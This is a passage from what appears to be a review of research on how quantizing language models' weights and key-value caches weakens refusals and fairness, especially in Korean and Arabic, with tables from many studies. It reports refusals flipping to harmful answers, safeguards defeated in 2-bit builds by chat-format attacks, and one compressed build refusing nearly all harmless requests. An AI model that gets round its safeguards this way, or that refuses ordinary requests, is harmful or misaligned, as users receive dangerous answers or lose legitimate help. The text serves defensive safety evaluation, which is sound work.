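where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The following is a toy calculation from this formula, not a measurement of any model.

| Size of margin | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|
| 3σ | 0.1% |
| 2σ | 2.3% |
| 1σ | 15.9% |
| 0.5σ | 30.9% |

A request that the model refuses by a margin of one standard deviation is over a hundred times as likely to flip as one it refuses by a margin of three. The formula does not include how rare the request is or how rare refusals are.

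Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested this formula on 4-bit reward models, which choose between replies by scoring them. In the 30 combinations of model and quantization method tested, at least 89% of flips occurred at margins below 2σ. One build changed 119 of 2,985 choices, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better, so its accuracy barely moved. The formula overestimated the number of flips in all 30 combinations, typically by 20–45%. It sometimes underestimated flips for chat models acting as judges, in one case predicting that 23.6% of decisions would flip when 37.6% did. The percentages in the toy calculation should therefore not be applied directly to refusals.

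Several studies support the broader prediction that responses with narrow margins are the most likely to change under compression. Hua and colleagues found uncertain responses 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites earlier work in which 4-bit quantization lowered confidence most where the original model's confidence was already low. In their study of cache quantization, Xu and colleagues attribute the sudden collapse of refusals in some models to narrow refusal margins.

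Two 2026 papers that Kaya discusses apply the idea to language models more directly. In a workshop paper on the theory of decision flips, Razan and Shivam compared the effects of real 4-bit rounding error and random weight noise on the margin at the first token. The refusals that broke were those with the narrowest margins in the original model, but the random-noise model predicted too few flips.

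Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (August 2026) studied 16 models and proposed that quantization mainly shrinks margins. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) gives their relationship as

m′ ≈ c · m + b

where m′ is the margin after quantization and c is usually below one. Shrinkage alone flips nothing, because multiplying a margin by 0.8 does not change its sign. The offset b determines the direction. In an invented case with c = 0.8 and b = −0.4, every refusal with an original margin below 0.5 becomes an answer, and no answer becomes a refusal. *Sirius-Tiamat* tested the relationship on a different kind of model, one that outputs decisions in a single pass, and found almost no shrinkage from rounding. Instead, margins shifted downwards by 0.02 at 8 bits and 1.23 at 3 bits, with growing noise around that shift.

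### How the two explanations fit together

The margin account and Kaya's results are compatible if margins determine which replies can change and the rounding error determines which way most of them go. For a small error, the new margin on a given prompt is approximately

m(W + aE) ≈ m(W) + a (g · E)

where g describes how sensitive that prompt's margin is to each weight. Reversing E reverses the change in the margin, and halving E halves it, much as the mirrored and rescaled versions behaved. A random error can push many prompts the same way by chance, as one Gaussian version of Llama did (+6.5 points), but over many random errors the pushes cancel.

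This reconciliation is a conjecture because Kaya did not measure margins. It would be wrong if a build's net shift came mainly from requests that the original model refused by a wide margin.

The results may not apply to the larger models that companies host, because Kaya's three models may be more sensitive to rounding. Shewale and colleagues found that the share of choices with margins below 2σ fell from 24.9% in a reward model with 0.6 billion weights to 7.0% in one with 8 billion. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports a similar pattern for refusals, with models below 4 billion weights generally less stable, although it detected refusals by keyword.

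### Larger losses in weaker languages without rarity

The same damage can eliminate more refusals in a language with weaker safeguards, as the earlier example with Llama's starting rates showed. The margin formula also gives the number of changes in each direction. The next toy calculation uses 1,000 hypothetical harmful requests in each of three languages. "Wide" means a margin of 3σ and "narrow" a margin of 1σ.

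| | English | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, wide margin | 900 | 400 | 300 |
| Refused, narrow margin | 50 | 300 | 200 |
| Answered, narrow margin | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Answered, wide margin | 0 | 200 | 300 |
| Refusals lost to random noise | 9 | 48 | 32 |
| Refusals gained from random noise | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Net change in refusal rate, in points | −0.1 | −3.2 | 0.0 |
| Net change if every margin also falls by 0.5σ, in points | −1.8 | −8.8 | −5.0 |

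With random noise alone, Language A's refusal rate falls by 3.2 points because it has three times as many narrow refusals as narrow answers. About 6.4% of responses flip in Language B too, but its refusal rate stays the same because equal numbers flip each way. If the build's error also pushes every margin equally towards compliance, the refusal rate falls much more in both languages than in English.

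Real low-resource languages may resemble Language A or B, since models often detect harmful requests in them without refusing. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found that quantizing AI agents that call software tools mostly multiplied mistakes the original agents already made, and only 0.18% were new. By analogy, the languages most at risk would be those in which the uncompressed model already answers some harmful requests.

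Rarity could still matter indirectly, because scarce safety data may narrow the margins. To test whether a language adds any fragility of its own, one could compare requests that the original model refuses by the same margin in English and in Swahili. If compression flips refusals equally often in both languages, the language adds no fragility. Kaya's main tests were in English, so they cannot show whether the same rounding error would push refusals in another language the same way.

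## What fails below four bits per weight

At around 4 bits per weight, most compressed models change too little to show whether refusals or other abilities fail first. Below that, whole behaviours disappear. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tracked several of these behaviours in the same models.

Ferrara tested Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B at eight precisions and Google's Gemma-4-31B at six, from 16 bits down to about two. The company Prism ML made a further model, Bonsai-27B, by retraining Qwen3.6-27B to work with 1-bit weights, so Bonsai-27B's behaviour reflects the retraining as well as the low precision.

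### Bits in the name and bits in the file

Ferrara measured each build's precision from its files rather than relying on its name. Both "3-bit" builds store more than four bits per weight (4.31 for Qwen and 4.01 for Gemma) because GGUF files mix several precisions. Qwen's "2-bit" build averages 2.79 bits per weight, with 2.13 in the multilayer perceptrons (the blocks that process each token separately), 3.55 in the attention weights and 4.53 in the output layer. In the same format, Gemma averages 2.22 bits.

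None of Ferrara's builds lies between 2.79 and 4.01 bits per weight, so the results don't show where in that range the damage starts. Because of these differences, sorting the results by name would make models appear to hold up well at 3 bits.

### Continuing an article that opens with a stereotype

The main test uses 160 prompts from CEB, a fairness benchmark. Each is a request to continue an article that opens with a stereotype, for example that atheist parents raise children with no moral compass. Ferrara counts an answer as a rebuttal if it challenges or corrects the stereotype or declines to continue. Each build answered every prompt five times. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the answers, with Google's Gemini as a second judge.

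The table gives percentages of Qwen's answers. The last two rows come from separate tests, XSTest and BBQ. XSTest includes 62 unsafe requests, and BBQ is a multiple-choice test in which the right answer is always that the text does not give enough information.

| Behaviour | 16 bits | 5.24 bits | 4.31 bits | 2.79 bits | 2.27 bits | 1-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuts the stereotype | 85.6 | 87.0 | 85.6 | 60.9 | 31.9 | 57.3 |
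| … by declining to continue | 26.1 | 27.4 | 18.6 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 2.9 |
| … by correcting the claim | 59.5 | 59.6 | 67.0 | 43.6 | 22.2 | 54.4 |
| Only repeats the opening | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 26.1 | 53.0 | 5.6 |
| Endorses the stereotype | 7.7 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 28.1 |
| Refuses an unsafe request | 97.7 | 98.4 | – | 98.1 | 96.4 | 99.4 |
| Avoids bias in multiple choice | 95.9 | 95.4 | – | 95.9 | 75.9 | 88.1 |

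At 4.0 bits per weight and above, the share of rebuttals in both model families stayed between 1.1 percentage points below and 4.4 points above the original. In all four builds at 2.79 bits or less, the share fell by 25 to 54 points. Gemma's share, for example, fell from 63.4% to 35.8% at 2.22 bits.

The rebuttal rates are probably too high, because a human annotator who labelled 80 of the answers found fewer rebuttals than either judge did. The drop is more certain. When Ferrara counted only answers that both judges labelled as rebuttals, the four builds still lost between 12.5 and 44.4 points.

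### Builds that stop writing and builds that go along

Qwen's two smallest quantized builds often copied the opening and then stopped, producing answers that Ferrara calls echoes. When echoes are excluded, the 2.79-bit build lost only 3.0 points of rebuttal compared with the original model's answers to the same prompts, so its main problem was failing to write the article at all. The 2.27-bit build still lost 19.7 points.

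A judge can also mistake echoes for endorsements. Before Ferrara added a rule for echoes, Claude labelled 55 of the roughly 209 from the 2.79-bit build as endorsements, although the words came from the benchmark.

The 1-bit model and Gemma's 2.22-bit build still produced answers, but endorsed the stereotype more often. The 1-bit model's rate rose by 20.4 points according to Claude and 17.4 according to Gemini. Gemma's rose by 16.9 and 5.0 points, so the size of its increase is much less certain. Nearly a quarter of Gemma's answers reached the length limit, often because the text repeated itself. Among the answers that finished, 38.6% endorsed the stereotype, compared with 28.2% at full precision.

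These two models lost different kinds of rebuttal. The 1-bit model almost stopped declining but corrected the claim nearly as often as before. Gemma's corrections fell from 52.8% to 28.3% of answers, while its declines fell only from 10.6% to 7.5%. Retraining may explain the 1-bit model's pattern, for instance if the new training data contained few examples of declining.

A second set of prompts, MBTP, contains requests for advice, stories and posts that take a claim about a social group for granted. Rebuttal rates on these prompts fell by 11.6 points for the 1-bit model and 13.4 points for Gemma's smallest build, but their endorsement rates rose by only about two points. The 1-bit model mostly switched to fulfilling the request without asserting the claim. Over half of Gemma's answers hit the length limit. Qwen's endorsement rate was about 17% from 8.51 down to 4.31 bits when it reasoned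 before answering, compared with 30–32% without reasoning. At 2.79 bits, the rate with reasoning rose to 22%.

MBTP has 40 prompts in each of eight languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. Because all eight have plenty of training text, the results cannot show whether safeguards weaken more in low-resource languages. Each language's prompts also concern a different nationality, so a gap between two languages could come from the subject matter.

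### Whether plain refusal went first

In Qwen, refusal of direct harmful requests outlasted the other behaviours. At 2.79 bits, the build refused 98.4% of such requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, compared with 99.3% for the original model, but a quarter of its articles already echoed their openings. At 2.27 bits, its refusal rate was still within 3 points of the original, although it echoed more than half of the openings and its multiple-choice score had fallen by 20 points.

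Gemma's result is harder to interpret. At 2.22 bits, it refused 93.0% of direct harmful requests, down from 98.6%, while its multiple-choice score rose slightly to 100%. Its rebuttal rate fell 27.6 percentage points and its refusal rate only 5.7, but refusals fell more in log-odds (1.67 against 1.13) because failures to refuse became five times as common. The build also fell into repetition loops, so its general ability had suffered too. Ferrara ran the refusal tests on only two versions of Gemma, which is too few to tell which behaviour began to fail first.

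One early change in Qwen did involve a kind of refusal. At 4.31 bits per weight, 7.5 percentage points of its answers switched from declining to continue the article to correcting the claim, while the total share of rebuttals stayed the same. The original model had declined only about a quarter of the time, so many of these decisions may have been close. A test that counted only explicit refusals would have shown a loss of safety, although the model had changed how it objected.

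*The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, an August 2026 commentary by Ferrara, said that compressed models keep passing refusal and multiple-choice checks. In the later results, though, those checks together flagged all three builds that clearly lost rebuttals among the articles they did continue. For the two builds that kept writing, the warning was a shift of only 3 to 8 points in some other behaviour, which would give a developer little idea that rebuttals had fallen by more than 25 points.

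Ferrara did not test knowledge or reasoning, so echoes and loops are the main evidence about general ability. Even so, the Qwen results contradict the claim that refusals fail first. They agree with Kadadekar's results for most GGUF builds of smaller models, in which refusals seldom fell before quality did.

### Withholding an answer at 3 bits

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, quantized Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini to 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits, in groups of 64 weights. The 3-bit builds probably fall in the range that Ferrara's builds don't cover, since they would take about 3.5 bits per weight with the same overhead per group as in Kaya's format.

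They used 12,148 BBQ questions, again with "unknown" as the right answer, and asked each one five times. They then counted the questions on which the original model never gave the stereotyped answer but the quantized model gave it at least once.

| Model | New stereotyped answers, 4-bit | Rise in perplexity, 4-bit | New stereotyped answers, 3-bit | Rise in perplexity, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
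| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.2% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.6% | 2.8% | 17.7% | 10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.4% | 10.5% | 21.1% | 83.3% |

Rath and Maliakkal conclude that standard quality measures miss this damage, and Mistral is their best example. In the other two models, a developer would easily notice the rise in perplexity at 3 bits. In all three models, bias and perplexity both worsened most between 4 and 3 bits, so the table provides little evidence that bias appears before general damage.

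They also describe the change as a return to stereotypes learned before safety training, but their averages look more like guessing. Between 16 and 3 bits, "unknown" fell from 76.4% to 63.1% of answers, and the stereotyped answer rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. By subtraction, answers that named the other person rose almost as much, from 6.1% to 12.7%. On questions where the original model nearly always chose the stereotype, the 3-bit versions chose it less often.

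Results in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) fit that reading. One of its tests, StereoSet, measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to one that reverses the stereotype, so the score does not depend on how often the model answers "unknown". In four models quantized to 3 bits with AWQ, this preference changed by between −2.3 and +0.8 points. At 3 bits, then, models seem to become less likely to withhold an answer, without a matching rise in their preference for stereotypes.

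### Small models at 2 bits

Small models lose ordinary knowledge in the same range. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports how well GGUF builds could define words. In the Q4_K_M format, models with at least a billion weights kept their accuracy, apart from one build that lost 5%. In smaller formats, models of up to about two billion weights lost the meanings of rare words while still writing fluently. Some 2-bit builds were unusable and failed even on common words. In one, perplexity rose to about 2,400 times its original value.

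The loss of rare words matches the long-tail account's prediction, at least for vocabulary. But it also means that a small model's refusals may fail at 2 bits along with much of its knowledge. Ferrara cites *Quantization Breaks the Format* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2026), a study of small models in which attacks through the chat format (the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply) defeated the safeguards of 2-bit builds meant for phones and laptops.

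### Rounding a model's working memory

Developers also compress the numbers that a model computes while it runs. For every token in a conversation, each attention layer computes two vectors, a key and a value. To write the next token, the layer compares a new vector, the query, with all the earlier keys and uses the matches to weight the values:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each vector. The model stores the keys and values for the text so far in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. In long conversations, this cache can take up most of the memory in use. Storing it in fewer bits saves space but adds a rounding error to each comparison, even if the weights stay at 16 bits.

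Xu and colleagues measured how this error affects refusals. The table shows the share of 520 harmful requests that each model refused, for seven of their eleven models. The figures in brackets are perplexity divided by its value with a 16-bit cache.

| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 61.9% (1.03) | 63.5% (1.35) | 17.7% (27) |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 91.9% | 88.5% (1.03) | 74.6% (1.26) | 16.9% (42) |
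| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8% | 91.9% (1.09) | 47.7% (9.1) | 14.4% (14,000) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 98.8% (1.02) | 98.3% (1.5) | 8.1% (335) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 94.4% (1.12) | 96.3% (4.8) | 40.6% (254) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 98.8% | 99.0% (1.10) | 98.1% (3.6) | 1.5% (2,700) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 10.0% (6,900) | 19.4% (10,700) | 20.2% (8,100) |

No single bit-width was safe for every model. Qwen2.5-7B had lost most of its refusals at 4 bits, DeepSeek-7B lost half of them at 3, and Gemma-2-9B kept nearly all of them until 2. Even the much larger Qwen2.5-72B refused almost nothing at 2 bits.

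The 15.2% loss of refusals in Mistral-7B, mentioned earlier, occurred at 4 bits and counts only refusals that became answers. There were about 50 of these, but about 44 answers became refusals, so total refusals fell only from 328 to 322. In the terms used for Kaya's experiment, churn was high and the net shift was very small. Individual users would still notice the change, because the compressed model answered some requests that the original refused.

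Yi-1.5-9B at 3 bits is better evidence that refusals can weaken early. Its refusal rate fell by 17 points while its perplexity rose by 26%, and on a second set of 320 harmful requests the rate fell from 44.1% to 33.4%. By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly more often at 3 bits than before compression, even though its perplexity was nearly five times higher.

In Qwen2.5-7B, instruction following failed before refusal did. With an 8-bit cache, the model failed 23% of the formatting instructions it had previously followed, but answered only 0.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. At 4 bits, it could no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones that sounded dangerous. It answered most of the harmful requests and refused 97.2% of the harmless ones, up from 4.8%.

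The number of bits can also be a poor guide to how much compressing a cache weakens refusals. In vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, Xu and colleagues stored Qwen2.5-7B's cache in two 8-bit floating-point formats. Refusals fell from 99 of 100 requests to 93 with one format and 69 with the other. The second format uses most of its bits to cover a wide range of sizes and only two for fractional digits, so it can separate nearby values only about as well as a 3- or 4-bit grid.

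Xu and colleagues attribute the different thresholds partly to outlier channels, positions in the key and value vectors whose numbers are unusually large. Like a single large weight, one such channel makes the rounding coarser for the rest. If refusal depends on channels with small values, the coarser rounding can erase the signal. The models also differed in which layers were vulnerable. Rounding the cache of Qwen2.5-7B's first layer alone to 3 bits turned 68.8% of its refusals into answers on a smaller test set, whereas rounding any single layer's cache in Mistral-7B turned at most 34.2%.

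They further propose that the features behind refusal are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding than a model's activations as a whole. The argument compares signal-to-noise ratios:

SNR(refusal) = α · SNR(all)

where α is the average strength of the signal in each refusal dimension, divided by the average over all dimensions. An α between 0.001 and 0.01 would produce the proposed vulnerability. Xu and colleagues chose that range because it would explain their results, so it is a hypothesis about the cause and not a measurement of it. It also fits some models poorly. A weak refusal signal should have disappeared early in Llama-3.1-8B, where refusals instead survived a large rise in perplexity.

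## The direct test in English, Korean and Arabic

Testing whether compression weakens safeguards more in some languages than in others requires sending the same harmful requests to the same builds in several languages. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) did this in English, Korean and Arabic in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*. They concluded that quantization generally makes models less safe, especially outside English. They also proposed keeping the most safety-relevant weights at 16 bits, which the next section covers.

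The test covered the chat versions of Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and five quantization methods. GPTQ and AWQ store the weights in 4 bits. SmoothQuant, FP8 and LLM.int8() use 8 bits for both the weights and the activations.

Each build answered the 315 MultiJail prompts three times in each language, with a different random seed for each run. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite labelled every reply as safe, unsafe or invalid, using instructions that Deng and colleagues had written for GPT-4. Safe replies are either refusals or answers that contain nothing harmful. An invalid reply is not a natural sentence or has nothing to do with the request.

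### Safe replies at 4 and 8 bits

The table gives the percentage of safe replies before and after 4-bit quantization.

| Build | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, GPTQ | 92.9 → 93.4 | 50.9 → 43.9 | 57.1 → 55.8 |
| Gemma, AWQ | 92.9 → 93.7 | 50.9 → 45.3 | 57.1 → 56.0 |
| Llama, GPTQ | 83.3 → 78.7 | 15.2 → 6.9 | 31.9 → 15.3 |
| Llama, AWQ | 83.3 → 80.6 | 15.2 → 9.6 | 31.9 → 24.7 |
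| Qwen, GPTQ | 87.1 → 87.0 | 81.3 → 74.5 | 81.4 → 72.3 |
| Qwen, AWQ | 87.1 → 87.7 | 81.3 → 80.2 | 81.4 → 77.6 |

In all six builds, Korean and Arabic lost more percentage points than English. The average change was −0.9 points in English, −5.7 in Korean and −6.5 in Arabic.

The 8-bit builds changed much less, except for Gemma with SmoothQuant, which produced almost nothing but invalid text. In the other eight, safe replies fell by an average of 0.1 points in English, 1.1 in Korean and 1.5 in Arabic. The largest fall was 5.4 points, in Arabic, for Llama with SmoothQuant.

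Safeguards in English also mostly held on two further tests. Do-Not-Answer has 939 instructions that a model should decline. HEx-PHI has 300 harmful instructions, and Al Hakim and colleagues ran each one under 49 sampling settings and kept the most harmful reply. No 4-bit build's attack success rate rose by more than three points on either test.

### The GPTQ builds under three measures

The GPTQ builds of Llama and Qwen had the largest falls in Arabic. The next table shows the three measures of loss defined at the start.

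| Model and language | Points lost | Share of baseline lost | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, English | 4.6 | 5% | 0.30 |
| Llama, Korean | 8.4 | 55% | 0.89 |
| Llama, Arabic | 16.5 | 52% | 0.95 |
| Qwen, English | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Qwen, Korean | 6.8 | 8% | 0.40 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 9.1 | 11% | 0.52 |

English lost the least on every measure in both models. In Llama, whether Korean or Arabic lost more depends on the measure. Arabic lost twice as many points as Korean, but a slightly smaller share of its baseline. Korean started at only 15.2%, so it could not have lost the 16.5 points that Arabic did.

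Qwen provides the fairer test because its three languages started within six points of one another. Its rate fell by 9.1 points in Arabic and 0.1 points in English, a difference that equal damage in every language would not explain. In the model used earlier for Llama's starting rates, where compression lowers every request's score by the same amount, a reduction large enough to lower Qwen's Arabic rate by 9.1 points would also have lowered its English rate by about seven.

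### Which differences are larger than chance

Al Hakim and colleagues report how much the results varied between seeds, but do not test whether languages differ significantly. If we treat the 315 prompts as independent and ignore the repeated runs, the standard error of each change is roughly 2.5 to 3.5 points for Llama and Qwen, and about four for Gemma in Korean and Arabic.

On that basis, both GPTQ builds' drops in Korean and Arabic are at least two standard errors from zero. Llama's drop in English is only 1.5 standard errors from zero, so it could be due to chance.

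The claim about languages depends on the difference between two changes, which is less certain than either change alone. The table shows this difference, D, which is the change in the other language minus the change in English, in percentage points.

| Build | D, Korean | D, Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, GPTQ | −7.5 | −1.9 |
| Gemma, AWQ | −6.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama, GPTQ | −3.8 | −12.0 |
| Llama, AWQ | −3.0 | −4.6 |
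| Qwen, GPTQ | −6.7 | −9.0 |
| Qwen, AWQ | −1.7 | −4.4 |

Each D has a standard error of four to five points. Only the two Arabic results under GPTQ have 95% intervals that exclude zero (−20.9 to −3.0 for Llama and −17.4 to −0.6 for Qwen). With twelve comparisons, one such result could easily occur by chance.

The results together are stronger evidence than any one of them alone. All twelve values are negative, and they average −4.8 points in Korean and −5.6 in Arabic. If results for different models are independent, the standard error of each average is a little over two points. That is probably an overestimate, because each build and its original answered the same prompts and each prompt was run three times. An extra loss outside English is therefore likely, at least in the share of safe replies.

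### A damaged Llama build

The Llama build with the largest falls also did much worse in English on SafetyBench, a set of 11,434 multiple-choice questions about safety. Its accuracy dropped from 76.5% to 34.7%, which is close to what guessing would score on questions with three options. If GPTQ damaged this build broadly, its loss of safe replies may have little to do with safeguards in particular.

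Other English results are evidence against a general collapse. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies to ordinary requests with those of an older model, the build won 65.8% of comparisons, down from 66.8%. Its accuracy on MBBQ, a multiple-choice test of social stereotypes, fell from 78.8% to 76.6%.

The scoring method may explain the contrast. For SafetyBench, Al Hakim and colleagues took the answer from the probabilities the model gave to the options, not from text it wrote. A build can get those probabilities wrong and still hold a sensible conversation. They scored Jigsaw, a test of recognising toxic comments, in a similar way, but report two conflicting sets of results for it. In the main results, the GPTQ build's score hardly changed (0.739 to 0.737, where 0.5 is chance). In the appendix, it fell from 0.567 to 0.446, below chance.

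Qwen's GPTQ build shows no such collapse. It lost 2.3 points on SafetyBench and won slightly more AlpacaEval comparisons than the original. Its extra losses in Korean and Arabic are therefore better evidence than Llama's larger losses, though English tests cannot rule out damage to its command of Korean or Arabic.

### Invalid text and harmful answers

A fall in safe replies can mean more harmful answers or more unusable text, which the appendix reports separately. The table shows the changes in percentage points, which don't always sum to zero because of rounding and a few unlabelled replies.

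| Build | Korean: safe | Korean: harmful | Korean: invalid | Arabic: safe | Arabic: harmful | Arabic: invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, GPTQ | −7.0 | +5.7 | +1.5 | −1.4 | −1.4 | +2.5 |
| Gemma, AWQ | −5.6 | +4.1 | +1.9 | −1.2 | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| Llama, GPTQ | −8.4 | −5.8 | +14.1 | −16.5 | −6.1 | +22.8 |
| Llama, AWQ | −5.6 | −3.9 | +9.5 | −7.2 | −10.3 | +17.8 |
| Qwen, GPTQ | −6.8 | +3.2 | +3.6 | −9.1 | +3.1 | +6.0 |
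| Qwen, AWQ | −1.1 | +1.0 | +0.2 | −3.8 | +1.4 | +2.4 |

Llama's 4-bit builds gave fewer harmful answers in Korean and Arabic than the original did. They also gave fewer safe replies, because invalid text increased by more than safe replies fell. In English, harmful answers from the GPTQ build rose by 3.2 points. Judged by the share of unsafe replies, the measure Deng and colleagues used, quantization made Llama more dangerous in English and less dangerous in Korean and Arabic.

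Llama's results were odd even before quantization, with invalid replies 58.1% of the time in Korean and 46.0% in Arabic. Only 15.2% of its replies were safe in Korean and 31.9% in Arabic. Aziz and colleagues, using different prompts, found that the same model refused 50.5% of harmful requests in Korean and 79.7% in Arabic. For Qwen, the two studies agree to within about four percentage points.

The Korean results also varied widely between seeds. The original Llama's share of invalid replies had a standard deviation of 13.2 points across the three runs, while random sampling of 315 independent replies should give less than three points. Something besides sampling probably differed between the runs, such as the language the model tended to reply in. This makes Llama's Korean result particularly unreliable.

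In Gemma, by contrast, most of the fall in Korean came from harmful answers, which rose by 5.7 points under GPTQ and 4.1 under AWQ. Harmful answers in English fell slightly. Qwen is in between, with harmful answers accounting for a third to a half of its losses under GPTQ.

Another way to remove the effect of invalid text is to count only the intelligible replies. In each of the three languages, 87% to 89% of the original Qwen's intelligible replies were safe. Under GPTQ, that share fell by 0.2 percentage points in English, 4.1 in Korean and 4.4 in Arabic. This is the most even comparison in the study, but neither the Korean nor the Arabic drop is clearly distinguishable from chance, and the prompts that got intelligible replies differed before and after compression.

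The increase in harmful answers is not statistically clear for any single build. The standard error is about 2.6 points for Qwen in Korean and 4 for Gemma. Averaged over the four Gemma and Qwen builds, harmful answers rose by 3.5 points in Korean and 1.1 in Arabic, and fell by 0.4 in English. These averages give some sign of extra harm in Korean, but much less than the headline figures for safe replies suggest.

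The broken Gemma build shows how much the treatment of invalid text can change a safety score. On MultiJail, 99.8% of its English replies were classified as invalid and none as harmful. On Do-Not-Answer and HEx-PHI, where the classifiers had no category for invalid text, its attack success rate was 100%.

### How weak language skills distort safety scores

The same problem affects studies of uncompressed models. Deng and colleagues found that Llama-2-chat had the lowest rate of unsafe replies among three open models, but they could not tell how much of this was real safety because many of its replies were invalid, including 44% of those in Thai. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes a model that refused 66% of the time in an experiment with mixed-language prompts, but would score 96% on a benchmark with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels. Many of the remaining replies were confused,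 and the researchers point out that a model with better language skills might refuse or give harmful answers instead.

One remedy is to check whether the model understood the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) asked models to summarise each harmful goal in English and label its intent. Four models with 3 to 14 billion weights recovered 99.2% of the goals from English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% from requests in four lower-resource languages. Their average rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in those languages. The fall came from requests the models had not understood, as the rate on the other requests was about as high as in English.

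Limits on reply length can also distort the comparison. Text in non-Latin scripts usually takes more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off more of the replies. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that a 768-token limit lowered harmfulness scores outside English for this reason. The limit had little effect on refusals, because models usually refuse in the first few sentences. If a compressed model also writes longer or more repetitive text, truncation could hide some of the harm that compression causes.

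These problems can all bias a comparison of languages in either direction. For example, if compression makes a model's Korean harder to understand, counting invalid replies as unsafe exaggerates the damage to its safeguards, while counting only harmful answers can make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

### Reading ability in four languages

The study does not test general ability in Korean or Arabic, but MBBQ partly tests it in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. About half of its questions come with a passage that contains the answer, so they mainly test reading. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy on these questions.

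| Build | English | Spanish | Dutch | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, GPTQ | −2.5 | −1.4 | −4.2 | −2.7 |
| Gemma, AWQ | −3.4 | −3.9 | −4.6 | −3.9 |
| Llama, GPTQ | −0.5 | −0.7 | −2.6 | −5.7 |
| Llama, AWQ | −2.2 | −2.4 | −3.8 | −10.9 |
| Qwen, GPTQ | −2.0 | −3.1 | −1.4 | −3.7 |
| Qwen, AWQ | −1.4 | −3.4 | +1.4 | −4.0 |

Spanish and Dutch lost about 2.5 points on average, slightly more than English (2.0). Turkish lost 5.2, about three points more than English. This extra loss does not involve harmful requests, and it is more than half as large as the average extra loss of safe replies in Korean and Arabic.

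Korean and Arabic might have lost more ability than Turkish, because Marchisio and colleagues found larger average losses in languages with non-Latin scripts. In the GPTQ build of Llama-3.1-8B that von Rad and colleagues tested, the extra loss of general knowledge outside English averaged 6.7 points over 14 languages. With that figure as a stand-in for the missing capability control, what remains of the extra change in safe replies is

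T(Arabic) = −12.0 − (−6.7) = −5.3

T(Korean) = −3.8 − (−6.7) = +2.9

Less than half of Llama's extra loss in Arabic remains, and none of its extra loss in Korean. The calculation is only an illustration, since it combines two separately made builds and uses an average over 14 languages, but it shows that ordinary loss of ability could account for a large part of the result.

Under GPTQ, Qwen lost an extra 6.7 points in Korean and 9.0 in Arabic. On the longer tests of 4-bit builds described earlier, the largest extra losses of ability were about eight points. Qwen's losses are therefore near the top of the range for ordinary ability, but not clearly outside it.

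### Bias by language

The fairness results do not show a consistent disadvantage for languages other than English. On the MBBQ questions whose passage does not contain the answer, the bias score is

(stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / questions

A score of zero means a model's wrong guesses favour neither side. Excluding the broken Gemma build, the scores changed by at most 0.005 in English and 0.013 in the other languages. The largest change, for Qwen with LLM.int8() in Turkish, amounts to roughly one more stereotyped answer per hundred questions.

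English scores changed more than French scores on CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model gives a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences. Across the working builds, the distance from a neutral score of 50% changed by an average of 0.8 points in English and 0.4 in French. Some of these changes reduced bias, including the largest in English, a 3.5-point improvement for Qwen with SmoothQuant.

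Ferrara cites the study as evidence that quantization damages fairness most outside English. The MBBQ results fit that claim, but the differences are very small, and the CrowS-Pairs results suggest the opposite.

### Medium-resource languages and English calibration text

The study's most important gap for the language claim is that it tests no low-resource languages. Deng and colleagues put Korean and Arabic in their middle tier, so the study cannot show what happens in Swahili, Javanese or Yoruba. If anything, safety training serves Korean and Arabic better than those languages, and Qwen's baseline of 81% in both confirms that its safeguards were working.

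Al Hakim and colleagues also can't separate the effect of language from that of calibration text. They followed each method's original recipe, and Chimoto and colleagues note that such recipes typically use only English text for calibration. FP8 and LLM.int8() adapt to each input as the model runs instead of using calibration text. The larger losses at 4 bits could therefore come from the lower precision or from using English text to choose which weights to preserve. Testing a 4-bit build made without calibration text would help to distinguish the two.

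### A smaller test that includes Swahili

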